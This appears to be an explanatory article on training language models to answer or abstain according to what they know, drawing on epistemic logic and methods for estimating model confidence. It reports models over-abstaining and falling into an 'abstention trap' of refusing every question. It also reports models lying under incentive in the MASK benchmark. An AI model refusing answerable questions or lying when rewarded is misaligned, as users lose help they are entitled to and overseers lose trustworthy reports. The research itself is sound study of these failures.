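# Training AI systems to act on what they know: targets set by epistemic state rather than by input

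## Targets set by the input and targets set by what the model knows

Developers train most AI systems on examples that pair an input with a correct output, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it or a sentence with its translation. The correct output is the same for every system. For some behavior, though, the right output depends on what the system knows. A language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word, should answer a question if it knows the answer and otherwise say that it doesn't know. A household robot should carry on if its instructions are clear to it and otherwise ask. To train systems to act this way, developers need to measure what each system knows and set its targets accordingly.

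An input-based target depends only on the question, while a state-dependent target also depends on the model being trained. For example, if a developer asks two models "Which astronomer first identified Neptune through a telescope, in 1846?" ten times each, with some randomness in how they choose their words, model A might give the correct answer, Johann Gottfried Galle, nine times. Model B might never name Galle, and instead vary between Herschel, Le Verrier and others. An ordinary question-answering dataset uses an input-based target, which is "Galle" for both models. A state-dependent target would be "Galle" for model A and "I don't know" for model B.

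Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built a dataset of state-dependent targets for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model. They sampled ten replies to each of a large set of trivia questions. If the model counted as knowing the answer, the target was one of its own correct replies; otherwise, it was a stock refusal. By default, a question counted as known only if all ten replies were correct, so even model A, at nine out of ten, would have learned to refuse the Neptune question. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) still uses a two-way split, keeping the answers that a model gets right and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know".

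### The notation

Most of this training uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects inputs with desired outputs and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make each desired output more likely. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies inputs without desired outputs. The model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The target is written out in full in supervised fine-tuning and implied by the scoring in reinforcement learning.

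Write x for the input and y* for the target. An input-based target is then y*(x), and a state-dependent one is y*(x, s(x)), where s(x) is the model's state with respect to x. For factual questions, s(x) can be the probability that the model's answer is correct. With a confidence threshold τ, the rule for the Neptune question reads:

- y*(x, s(x)) = the correct answer to x, if s(x) ≥ τ
- y*(x, s(x)) = "I don't know", if s(x) < τ

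With τ at 0.8, model A (s about 0.9) should answer and model B (s about 0) should not.

The notation makes s look like a second, independent input, and for a model with frozen weights it isn't one. The state comes from the weights and the input together. Hold the weights still and s(x) is itself a function of x, so that y*(x, s(x)) collapses into an ordinary function of x. A developer could write out the right response of model B to every question, once and for all, and the result would look like any other dataset. The two kinds of target come apart only when something other than the question varies: the developer swaps in a different model, or training changes the weights, or the model learns something between one asking and the next, say from an encyclopedia entry that names Galle. (This last case assumes that x is the question alone. If x includes the encyclopedia entry, s is a function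 of x again.)

A set of state-dependent targets therefore applies to only one model at one stage of its development. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) builds this into its definitions. Its function k(x) is 1 if a particular version of a model knows the answer to x, and −1 if it does not. A second function, c, gives a response 1 for a correct answer, −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The response gets credit only when k times c equals 1, so a correct answer gets none if the model is classed as not knowing it, since the model presumably got lucky. The paper contrasts this with training a model to be harmless, where people decide which responses are harmful and can apply the same standard to every model. The boundary between what a model knows and doesn't know depends on that model's abilities, and may move as soon as the model is trained on these targets.

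Some researchers define honesty differently because of this dependence on the model. In *HonestLLM*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that a definition based on knowledge differs for every model, since only some models were trained on sources that name the mayor of Chicago in 1895. They instead use six fixed categories of request that a language model without tools cannot properly handle, such as a demand for a YouTube channel's live subscriber count. These input-based targets work well enough for such requests, but they don't cover the 1895 question, on which models differ. The categories also assume that the model has no live connection to outside sources, which is why Gao and colleagues exclude systems with tools and databases. A model with a web browser would be wrong to decline to look up the subscriber count.

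### Knowledge, confidence and two sorts of uncertainty

An epistemic state is what a system knows, believes or is uncertain about at a given moment, as distinct from the input it receives. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it by sampling repeatedly, asking the model to rate itself or reading its internal activations. Each of these methods is sometimes wrong. Most of this literature uses "knows" in a weak sense. Yang and colleagues, for example, treat a model as knowing an answer if it can produce it.

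Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A model can be calibrated without knowing much. Model B would be perfectly calibrated if it gave a few percent confidence to each of its guesses about Neptune, and about everything else it doesn't know, because only a few percent of such guesses are right. Abstention means declining to answer, typically by saying "I don't know". Over-abstention means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly, as model A would do under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

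Model B's uncertainty about Neptune is epistemic because a definite answer exists and the model lacks it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or in the world, as with the next roll of a fair die. Test sets for "knowing what you don't know" differ in a similar way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) contrasts its own questions with those of SelfAware, an earlier dataset of questions that nobody can answer because they are subjective or speculative, or because there is no scientific consensus. Its own questions mostly have definite answers that the model lacks because the event came after its training data ended, the fact is obscure, or the tester left a figure out of the document.

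If nobody can answer a question, the same refusal is right for every model, so y*(x) is enough. The target needs to depend on s(x) only when the uncertainty is epistemic. A model could do well on SelfAware by learning to recognize the wording of speculative questions, and still invent an astronomer when asked about Neptune.

### Four behaviors with the same structure

Factual questions are the best-studied case, but the same form of target covers three other behaviors.

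| Behavior | State consulted | Act if it holds | Act if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answering | The model can answer the question reliably | Answer | Say "I don't know" |
| Clarifying | The model finds only one plausible reading of the request | Proceed | Ask which reading the user means |
| Deferring | The system is confident enough that its decision is right | Act | Hand the decision to a human |
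| Exploring | The agent knows enough about an action to rule out disaster | Try the action | Hold back, or ask someone trusted |

The target in the second row also depends on the model's epistemic state, which is easy to overlook because ambiguity seems to be a property of the request. Suppose someone asks for the population of Springfield. A model that has information on a dozen towns of that name should ask which one the user means. If the model has information only on the one in Illinois, it has no basis for asking, and a training example that makes it ask anyway teaches it to ask questions without a reason. The consequences of a mistake also differ between rows. An unnecessary "I don't know" wastes a little of the user's time, whereas a wrong guess during exploration can wreck the robot.

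### Imitating someone who knows more

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic on making assistants helpful, honest and harmless, ties a model's honesty to what the model itself knows. Its account of honesty includes calibration and candor about the model's own capabilities and level of knowledge. The paper adds that imitating the replies of a seemingly humble and honest expert is not enough. An assistant trained on polite human dialogue may imply that it can book a flight, because the people in the dialogue could.

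Two other works from 2021 explain why imitation goes wrong. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a very small formal case. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A learner sees many records of the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert was told. From these records it correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize:

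- P(a) = 1/2
- P(prize | a) = 1

When the learner chooses by sampling from what it has learned, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the opened box always held the prize in its data. The true probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The remedy they derive is for the learner to treat its own choice as an intervention, which carries no information about what was in the boxes beforehand. Much like this learner, model B writes "Herschel" and then completes the sentence as a writer who had looked up the answer would.

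Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains the practical consequence for behavior cloning, which trains a model to reproduce human demonstrations. A demonstrator who knows more than the model rarely needs to ask for information, so the model learns to ask just as rarely. It guesses instead, and acts as confidently as if it had been told. If the demonstrator knows less, the model gathers information it doesn't need. Differences in skill cause the same problem, so a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator too rarely. Gao's chief worry is that nothing in the output shows that the model guessed.

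The best-known version of the argument comes from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the development of ChatGPT, in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023, which Berkeley News published as a podcast. According to the technology site The Decoder, Schulman described a pre-trained model as containing a kind of graph of facts. Fine-tuning on a modest number of examples adds few facts but teaches the model a procedure for turning the graph into answers. If an example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to report what is in the graph. If another asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph contains nothing about it, the target "Solo" is still correct, but the model learns to answer without knowing. Training can also teach a model to withhold answers that the graph contains. Careful labeling does not prevent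 these errors, because the people who write the targets cannot see the graph.

In Schulman's remedy, demonstrations can teach a model to express doubt by hedging, challenging a premise or admitting an error, but reinforcement learning has to teach it when to do so. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, so a model that habitually guesses loses points whenever its guesses are wrong.

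Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, sets out this argument in detail and applies it to a practice common at the time, training a small open model (model B above) on the replies of a larger commercial one (model A). The larger model's replies, including "I don't know", depend on what it knows, so the small model learns both to invent answers it lacks and to refuse questions it could have answered.

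Goldberg goes too far in calling the argument provable, because it depends on what the model generalizes from a target it could not have produced. The model may learn to invent answers, or it may just memorize one more fact, which Goldberg grants would be harmless. Readers of the post also raised this, asking why "Solo" shouldn't enter the graph as it would have in pre-training, if fine-tuning changes all the weights. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, where supervised models made things up less often than models that had gone on to reinforcement learning. That comparison doesn't settle much, because Schulman's claim concerns supervised training on unfamiliar facts, and a test of it has to separate familiar facts from unfamiliar ones. Later studies did separate them, and *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) cites three, from 2024 and 2025, for the view that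 a mismatch between the facts of pre-training and those of fine-tuning is a key cause of fabricated answers.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A statement can match the world, or it can match what the speaker believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, reserve "truthful" for the first property and "honest" for the second. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
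- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.

A model that believes Le Verrier was the first to see Neptune, and says so, is honest but not truthful. If model B guessed "Galle" and stated it as fact, the statement would be true but not honest. For claims about astronomy, then, truthfulness is an input-based standard and honesty is a state-dependent one. "I don't know" is different because it is a claim about the speaker, so it is true when model B says it and false when model A does. A system that never states anything meets both definitions, so training must also reward answering.

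Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard for AI because an inspector can check a statement against the world without settling what it means for a program to believe something. A rule requiring only honesty would also leave a loophole, since a system rewarded for a convenient falsehood could comply by coming to believe it. Because no system can be right about everything, they propose in practice to forbid "negligent falsehoods", statements that current AI systems should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard still depends on knowledge, but mainly on what current AI systems can be expected to know rather than what a particular model knows.

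The case for training honesty is that a model can always achieve it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this point by formally defining an answer as honest if no other answer is more probable given the agent's beliefs. They also prove that in suitable environments, if the agent is in a position to work out the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones above some level of capability. Their definition leaves no room for abstention, however. If model B gives Herschel a 10% chance and everyone else less, "Herschel" is its honest answer. Yang and colleagues would call that reply a failure of honesty, because model B should have admitted that it did not know. Askell and colleagues could accept the guess if model B stated its 10% confidence. Reported gains in "honesty" may therefore measure different things.

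Yang and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that a model which knows the answer will generally give it unless someone has prompted or trained it to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the prompt gives the model a motive to lie. It gave 30 models prompts that rewarded a false statement about some fact, such as a request to draft a misleading press release, then asked neutral questions about the same fact to establish what each model believed. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The prompts were designed to draw out lies, so these figures are weak evidence of how models answer ordinary trivia questions. They do show a limit of the state-dependent targets described so far, which developers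 derive from a model's answers to neutral questions. Such a target can teach model A to say "Galle" when someone simply asks, without making it less willing to name someone else when it has a reason to.

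## Why a rule about the agent's own knowledge is circular

A rule such as "answer if you know, otherwise say that you don't" makes an agent's behavior depend on its knowledge, but following the rule can change what the agent knows. Computer scientists ran into this circularity in the 1980s and 1990s while designing programs for networked machines that exchange messages, and they worked out when such a rule has a definite meaning. Their agents ran fixed programs and were not trained, but training a model on targets that depend on what it knows creates a similar loop.

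### Programs that test for knowledge

An ordinary program tests things the machine can look up, such as the value of a variable. In *Reasoning about Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) describe knowledge-based programs, which can also test what the agent knows. These programs consist of instructions of the form "if you know P, do A". In one example, a sender has to get a single bit, a 0 or a 1, across an unreliable line, and its instruction is "if you don't know that the receiver has the bit, send it". The instruction doesn't specify how the sender finds out. The sender must wait for an acknowledgment if the line loses messages, but can stop after one message if the line delivers everything immediately. Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* gives an example closer to the Neptune rule, a specification for a database that should reply "Yes" if it knows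 a statement is true, "No" if it knows the statement is false, and otherwise "I don't know".

The definition of knowledge needs two terms. A run is one complete history of the system, and the agent's local state is all the information it has at a given moment. For a set R of possible runs:

- The agent knows P at a given moment if P is true at every moment, in every run in R, at which the agent has the same local state.

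The agent knows whatever is true in every situation it can't tell apart from the present one. It can never know something false, and it knows less when more situations are possible.

Halpern illustrates this with the program "if you know that x = 0, add 1 to y", run by an agent that sees y but not x. Suppose y starts at 0. If x might have any value, the agent never knows that x = 0, and y stays at 0. If x is 0 in every possible run, the agent knows this without seeing x, and y goes up at every step. The agent initially sees the same thing in both cases, and only the range of possible runs differs.

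### The fixed point

In Halpern's example, the starting conditions determine which values of x are possible. A rule about the agent's knowledge becomes circular when the agent's own actions help determine what is possible. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) explains that the result of a knowledge test depends on all the possible runs of the program, the possible runs depend on the agent's actions, and the actions depend on the result of the test. Running such a program is therefore not enough to find out what it does.

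The solution is to guess and check. Assume that some set of runs R is possible. Every knowledge test then has a definite result in each local state, so the knowledge-based program Pg becomes an ordinary program, written Pg^R. Work out all the runs that this ordinary program can produce. If they are the runs assumed at the start, the guess was consistent:

R = Runs(Pg^R)

A set R that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, and the ordinary program that generates R implements the knowledge-based program. The equation can have no solution, one solution or several.

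Fagin and colleagues show this with an agent that controls a single variable x, which starts at 0. The agent sees the current value of x and nothing else, so it has no clock and no memory. It runs one of two programs:

- Stay-0 program: if you know that x will stay 0, set x to 1.
- Become-1 program: if you know that x will become 1, set x to 1.

Only two runs need checking. Either x stays 0 forever ("never") or the agent sets it to 1 in the first step ("at once"). The agent can't wait and then act, because its local state doesn't change while x is 0, so the test keeps giving the same result.

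| Runs assumed possible | What the agent knows while x is 0 | Stay-0 program produces | Become-1 program produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | x will stay 0 | At once | Never |
| At once | x will become 1 | Never | At once |
| Both | Neither | Never | Never |

An implementation must have the same entry in the program's column as in the first column. The stay-0 program has no implementation, because it requires the agent to act exactly when the agent knows that it won't. The become-1 program has two implementations, an agent that acts immediately and an agent that never acts, and the program gives no reason to prefer either.

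These programs are contrived, but Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, found the same contradiction in a sensible-looking one. Suppose that every message arrives, but takes five rounds. A sender that repeats the bit until it knows the receiver has it will send it five times. To avoid this waste, the sender could stop as soon as it knows that the receiver will eventually get the bit. But if the program makes the sender send the bit in the first round, the sender already knows that the bit will arrive, so it shouldn't send it. If the program never makes it send the bit, the bit will never arrive, so it should. This program appeared in a draft of *Reasoning about Knowledge*, and several months passed before Halpern, Moses and their co-authors noticed the problem. They fixed it by having the sender stop if the receiver would get the bit even if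 the sender sent nothing more. To evaluate this counterfactual, they also consider runs in which the sender departs from its program. With this change, the sender sends one message and stops.

A program can have several implementations even when its test concerns only the present. In another example from Fagin and colleagues, a robot moves forward along a track with numbered positions, and its sensor may be off by one in either direction. Its program is "if you know that you are at position 2, 3 or 4, halt". One implementation halts only when the sensor reads 3, the one reading that guarantees a position in that range regardless of the robot's halting rule. The sensor may never read 3, in which case the robot passes through the range without halting. Another implementation halts at a reading of 3, 4 or 5. Those are the only possible readings at position 4, so this robot never gets past position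 4, and a reading of 5 can only mean that it is there. The robot therefore knows at a reading of 5 that it is in range, but only because its own rule is to halt at 3, 4 or 5.

### When there is exactly one implementation

Giving the robot a clock removes the ambiguity. The robot moves at most one position per step, so if the sensor reads 4 after three steps, the robot must be at position 3. The policy of halting only at a reading of 3 then fails as an implementation, because it doesn't use everything the robot knows.

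The general result requires that the tests concern only the present and that the agent always know what time it is. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) uses this guarantee for agents that know only the time and their current observation, and for agents with perfect recall, which remember all their observations and can tell the time by counting them. Neither condition is enough alone. The robot's test concerns the present, but without a clock its program has two implementations. A clock wouldn't fix the stay-0 program, because its test concerns the future.

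When both conditions hold, we can build the implementation step by step. The possible starting situations determine the result of every test at time 0, those results determine the actions, and the actions determine which situations are possible at time 1, where the procedure repeats. No test depends on later events. Fagin and colleagues prove a somewhat more general theorem that, apart from a technical condition on the admissible runs, replaces the clock with the requirement that whenever the agent doesn't know something, there is a situation no later than the present that the agent can't rule out and in which that thing is false.

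### The same loop in training

In training, the loop runs through the model's weights. The developer measures the state s of a model with weights θ, computes targets from it and trains the model on them. This produces new weights θ′, and with them a new state:

θ′ = Train(θ, y*(x, s_θ(x)))

Each round of training has well-defined targets, because they depend on what the model knows when the developer measures it. But users get the finished model, which should answer the questions whose answers it knows after training. The finished model should therefore be a fixed point, meaning that if the developer measured it again and computed new targets, they would match what it already does. Training is not guaranteed to produce such a model, and there may be more than one.

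Consider a third model that names Galle in 80% of its replies to the Neptune question, and a developer who counts the question as known if at least eight of ten replies are correct. The model will pass this test about two thirds of the time. If it passes, the developer trains it to answer "Galle", and it soon does so every time and passes again. If it fails, the developer trains it to say "I don't know", and it stops naming Galle and fails again. Both outcomes are stable, as with the become-1 program, and which one occurs depends on chance in the first ten samples.

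The second outcome depends on how the developer measures what the model knows. If the developer counts correct answers among the model's ordinary replies, a model that has learned to refuse looks the same as one that never knew. Halpern and Moses's repair suggests a better test, which is whether the model would be right if it had to answer. A developer who requires a guess and scores it may still get the answer "Galle".

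### Frozen labels, refreshed labels and rewards on current outputs

The simplest way to avoid the circularity is to measure the starting model once and freeze the labels. Cheng and colleagues did this, and *TIAR* (2026) describes a more lenient version, in which a question gets the target "I don't know" only if none of the sampled replies is correct. *Purging the Gray Zone* also fixes its targets before fine-tuning, but it selects the questions with a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Frozen labels give the developer one definite dataset, but it describes the starting model, which training immediately begins to change.

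*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) calls the resulting mismatch "dynamic conflict" and measures how much knowledge changes. The chat model LLaMA3-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on the exam questions it already answered most correctly and most confidently. Among the questions where its correctness had started below 0.5, correctness rose for 69%. Some of these increases may have been too small to change a label, but training on a fixed "I don't know" can still teach a model to refuse a question it has just become able to answer. The paper attributes a significant part of the over-abstention it observes to this conflict.

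Refreshing the labels between rounds of training keeps them closer to the current model, but the labels may never stop changing. Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)*, analyze an agent that can't see a variable x, which starts at 0. Its program is "if you know that x is not 1, set x to 3; if you know that x is not 3, set x to 1". If we assume that x never changes, the agent knows both things, so x might become 1 or 3. When we evaluate the tests again with those possibilities included, the agent knows neither, so x never changes. Repeated evaluation alternates between these two results forever, although two consistent solutions exist (x can become 1 but never 3, or the reverse). Training is probably less prone to this because it changes the model gradually instead of reversing every decision at once. Labels that stop changing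 are a good sign, but they show only that the model has reached a fixed point, which may be overcautious.

Reinforcement learning can measure the model's epistemic state at every step from the replies it already scores. In *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the current model answers each question several times. If any reply is correct, the question counts as within the model's knowledge, and the reward favors correct answers over abstention. Otherwise, the reward favors abstention. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to 16 replies per question. The paper calls the resulting boundary "policy-relative" because it depends on the current model, the number of replies and the sampling settings, and does not establish whether the knowledge is absent from the model's parameters.

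Such labels are never out of date, but they can be self-confirming. A model that always abstains gives no correct replies, so the rule in *KARL* classes every question as unknown and treats abstaining as correct. All the replies to a question also earn the same reward, so a method that learns by comparing them has no differences to learn from. Gao and colleagues saw models fall into this "abstention trap" under a simpler reward that ignored the knowledge boundary, often until they abstained on every question. They therefore begin with a stage in which only correct answers earn credit on part of the data, then switch entirely to the boundary-based reward. The first stage in effect steers the model away from the fixed point at which it never answers.

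### Where the analogy fails

Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, describe the knowledge in this theory as an external, information-based notion. An analyst who can survey all the possible runs ascribes it to the agent, which need not be able to report it or work it out. *Reasoning about Knowledge* ascribes knowledge even to wires. The definition also ignores the limits of computation, so every agent counts as knowing every theorem of arithmetic, because theorems are true in every situation. By the same reasoning, model B counts as knowing that Galle was the first to identify Neptune, unless the analyst includes possible histories in which somebody else did. The formal definition therefore doesn't help developers decide which trivia questions a language model should answer, and they have to measure what the model can produce.

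The theory also leaves the hardest part to the programmer, who must replace each knowledge test with a condition that the agent can check, such as "the sensor reads 3, 4 or 5". Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden partly automate this. The user guesses a condition, a program called a model checker searches for a situation in which the condition doesn't match what the agent knows, and the user corrects the guess until no such situation remains. Instead of such a condition, a neural network gets only examples labeled "known" and "unknown", from which it must learn to detect its own state. To apply the rule to new questions, model A needs a signal in its internal activations that distinguishes questions like the one about Neptune from those it would get wrong. Without that signal, it can only learn from the labels which topics and wordings tend to go with "I don't know".

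## Measuring what a model knows

To set the target to "Galle" for model A and "I don't know" for model B, a developer needs a value of s(x) for each model. A state estimator is any procedure that assigns this value, which represents the model's knowledge or confidence for a given input. The common estimators require different resources and different access to the model. They also measure somewhat different things, so they can disagree about the same model and question.

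In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) say that a good confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones and is calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence.

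A score can be well calibrated but rank questions badly, or the reverse. If a model is right on 30% of questions and reports 30% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the score is no help in deciding which questions to refuse. Ranking matters more for writing targets, because the developer can raise the threshold if all the scores are too high but can't fix a bad ranking by changing the threshold.

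### Accuracy over repeated samples

The most direct estimator is the one Cheng and colleagues used, the share of n sampled replies that match a reference answer:

s(x) = correct replies / n

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) sampled 30 answers per question in the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and treated the share that were correct as the ground truth for their other estimators to predict. The method requires generating and grading every sampled answer, and it works only for questions whose right answer is already known.

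The estimate is rough with few samples. Its standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), which for model A (s = 0.9) is 0.09 with ten samples and 0.05 with 30. Ten samples can't reliably distinguish a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. This measure also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]", which a model could get right about three times in four by picking a number at random.

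More samples reduce random error but still measure performance under only one prompt. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) took questions that models had already answered and put them into a game with a different prompt. On the questions they chose to answer, the models changed their answer nearly 30% of the time, although the new prompt contained nothing relevant to the subject.

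### Agreement among samples

If there is no reference answer, the developer can check whether the replies agree with each other. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten replies to a question and grouped those with the same meaning. Two replies belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the replies spread over the groups:

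SE(x) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of replies in group i. (In the full version, pᵢ also reflects the probability that the model assigned to each reply, but simple counting works about as well.) For the Neptune question, ten replies might give:

| Model | Replies | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Galle 9, Le Verrier 1 | 0.33 |
| Model B | Herschel 4, Le Verrier 3, Adams 2, Challis 1 | 1.28 |
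| A model with a fixed misconception | Le Verrier 10 | 0 |

Grouping replies by meaning affects the entropy. Suppose model A words its nine correct replies in three ways ("Galle", "Johann Galle", "It was Galle"), three replies each. If we counted every wording as a separate answer, model A's entropy would be 1.31, slightly higher than model B's. The method can also group replies wrongly. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as October 1, 1998, the method put these replies in different groups and classed the model as uncertain.

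Agreement measures how settled an answer is, so a model that always makes the same mistake looks more knowledgeable than model A, as the table's last row shows. Because of this weakness, the method's main one, Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and exclude errors that a model learned from its training data. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models from 2023, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against about 0.69 for entropy without grouping.

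Generating ten replies and comparing them takes a lot of compute if a developer has to label a large dataset or check every question from users. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the compute with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy, which starts from a prior over how the meanings are distributed and updates it with each sample.

### Asking the model

Kadavath and colleagues introduced two estimators that rely on the model's own judgment. For one of them, P(True), the prompt contains the question, an answer the model has proposed and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The estimate is the probability the model assigns to option A. Computing it requires access to the model's output probabilities, but takes only one short step after the answer.

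P(True) measures whether the model accepts a particular answer, not whether it can produce the right one. Models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. With no worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Calibration improved with 20 examples, and on short-answer tasks the judgments also improved when the prompt included five of the model's own sampled answers for comparison.

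The model predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output unit to the model and trained both on the results of repeated sampling. If 20 of 30 replies were correct, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". After training, the model can estimate P(IK) in a single pass, without generating text.

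After training on trivia questions alone, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic. Its AUROC was only 0.61 on completing passages from stories, where it predicted failure on almost every passage. Adding stories, arithmetic and code to the training data raised the story score to 0.85.

A P(IK) estimator might learn only which questions are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data. Each model predicted its own results slightly better than the other's, so the estimator had learned a little about the particular model.

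The approach that takes the least computation is to ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses this method because it needs only one reply and works with models that outsiders can access only through a company's interface. But models often give the same number regardless of the question. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models that take images as well as text, found that 80.7% of readable confidence statements were at the maximum, whether or not the answer was correct. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for P(True).

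Stated confidence also depends heavily on how the developer asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways:

- as a number from 0 to 100
- as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- as a decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing

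The formats produced different rankings of the questions, which suggests that they don't measure the same thing. The highest rank correlation between any two formats was 0.25, and stated confidence was almost unrelated to the decision to pass (−0.07). The models stated a confidence of 90% or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in 27% of those cases. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model acting on its stated confidence would have answered every time.

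Wang and Zhang suggest that stated confidence may reflect a communication style learned in training rather than what the model knows. Some prompts reduce overconfidence by asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each. But the review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence, though combining stated confidence with sampling can help.

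### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability:

s(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here h(x) is the list of activations, w and b are weights fitted to labeled examples, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The developer needs access to the activations and a set of labels, usually from repeated sampling. Once the probe is fitted, each estimate takes one pass through the model, or less if the probe uses an early layer.

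Probes can work before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict whether a model's program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for prompt length alone. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe fitted to trivia questions transferred to other datasets better than classifiers that saw only the text of the question, except on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

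A probe's training labels determine what it measures. The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) learn to predict semantic entropy, so they avoid the computation needed for sampling but, like semantic entropy itself, miss errors that a model makes consistently. Such a probe should give a high score to the model that always answers "Le Verrier", because its training labels count consistent answers as known. A probe trained to predict correctness could in principle catch this error, but it will reproduce any mistakes in the reference answers.

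A probe may also pick up the topic or wording of the question instead of the model's knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether a model's answers would disagree, and compared them with a simple classifier that used only the question's words. In nine of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe did no better than this classifier at the earliest layer where the probe became informative. At their best layers, the probes beat the classifier in all 11 tests, by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC, although picking the best of 21 layers exaggerates the advantage. So some of the signal probably comes from the model's knowledge, but less than a probe's AUROC alone would suggest.

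Other estimators use a model's internals without fitting a probe. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with the probability the model assigns to its own answer. They adjust it according to how strongly the layers thought to store facts change the model's activations, on the theory that these layers contribute more when the model knows something relevant. They use a set of test questions to choose a threshold that lets the model answer a desired share of questions. On average across six datasets, 75% of the answers the model gave were correct.

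### How the estimators compare

Ghosh and colleagues also compared agreement, probes and stated confidence on the same 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). It breaks down into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty

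Resolution measures how well the scores separate questions that the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Base uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.20 here. An estimator that always reported 28% would have a Brier score of 0.20, so a useful estimator must score lower.

| Estimator | Expected calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
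|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Linear probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Stated confidence, after adjustment | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |

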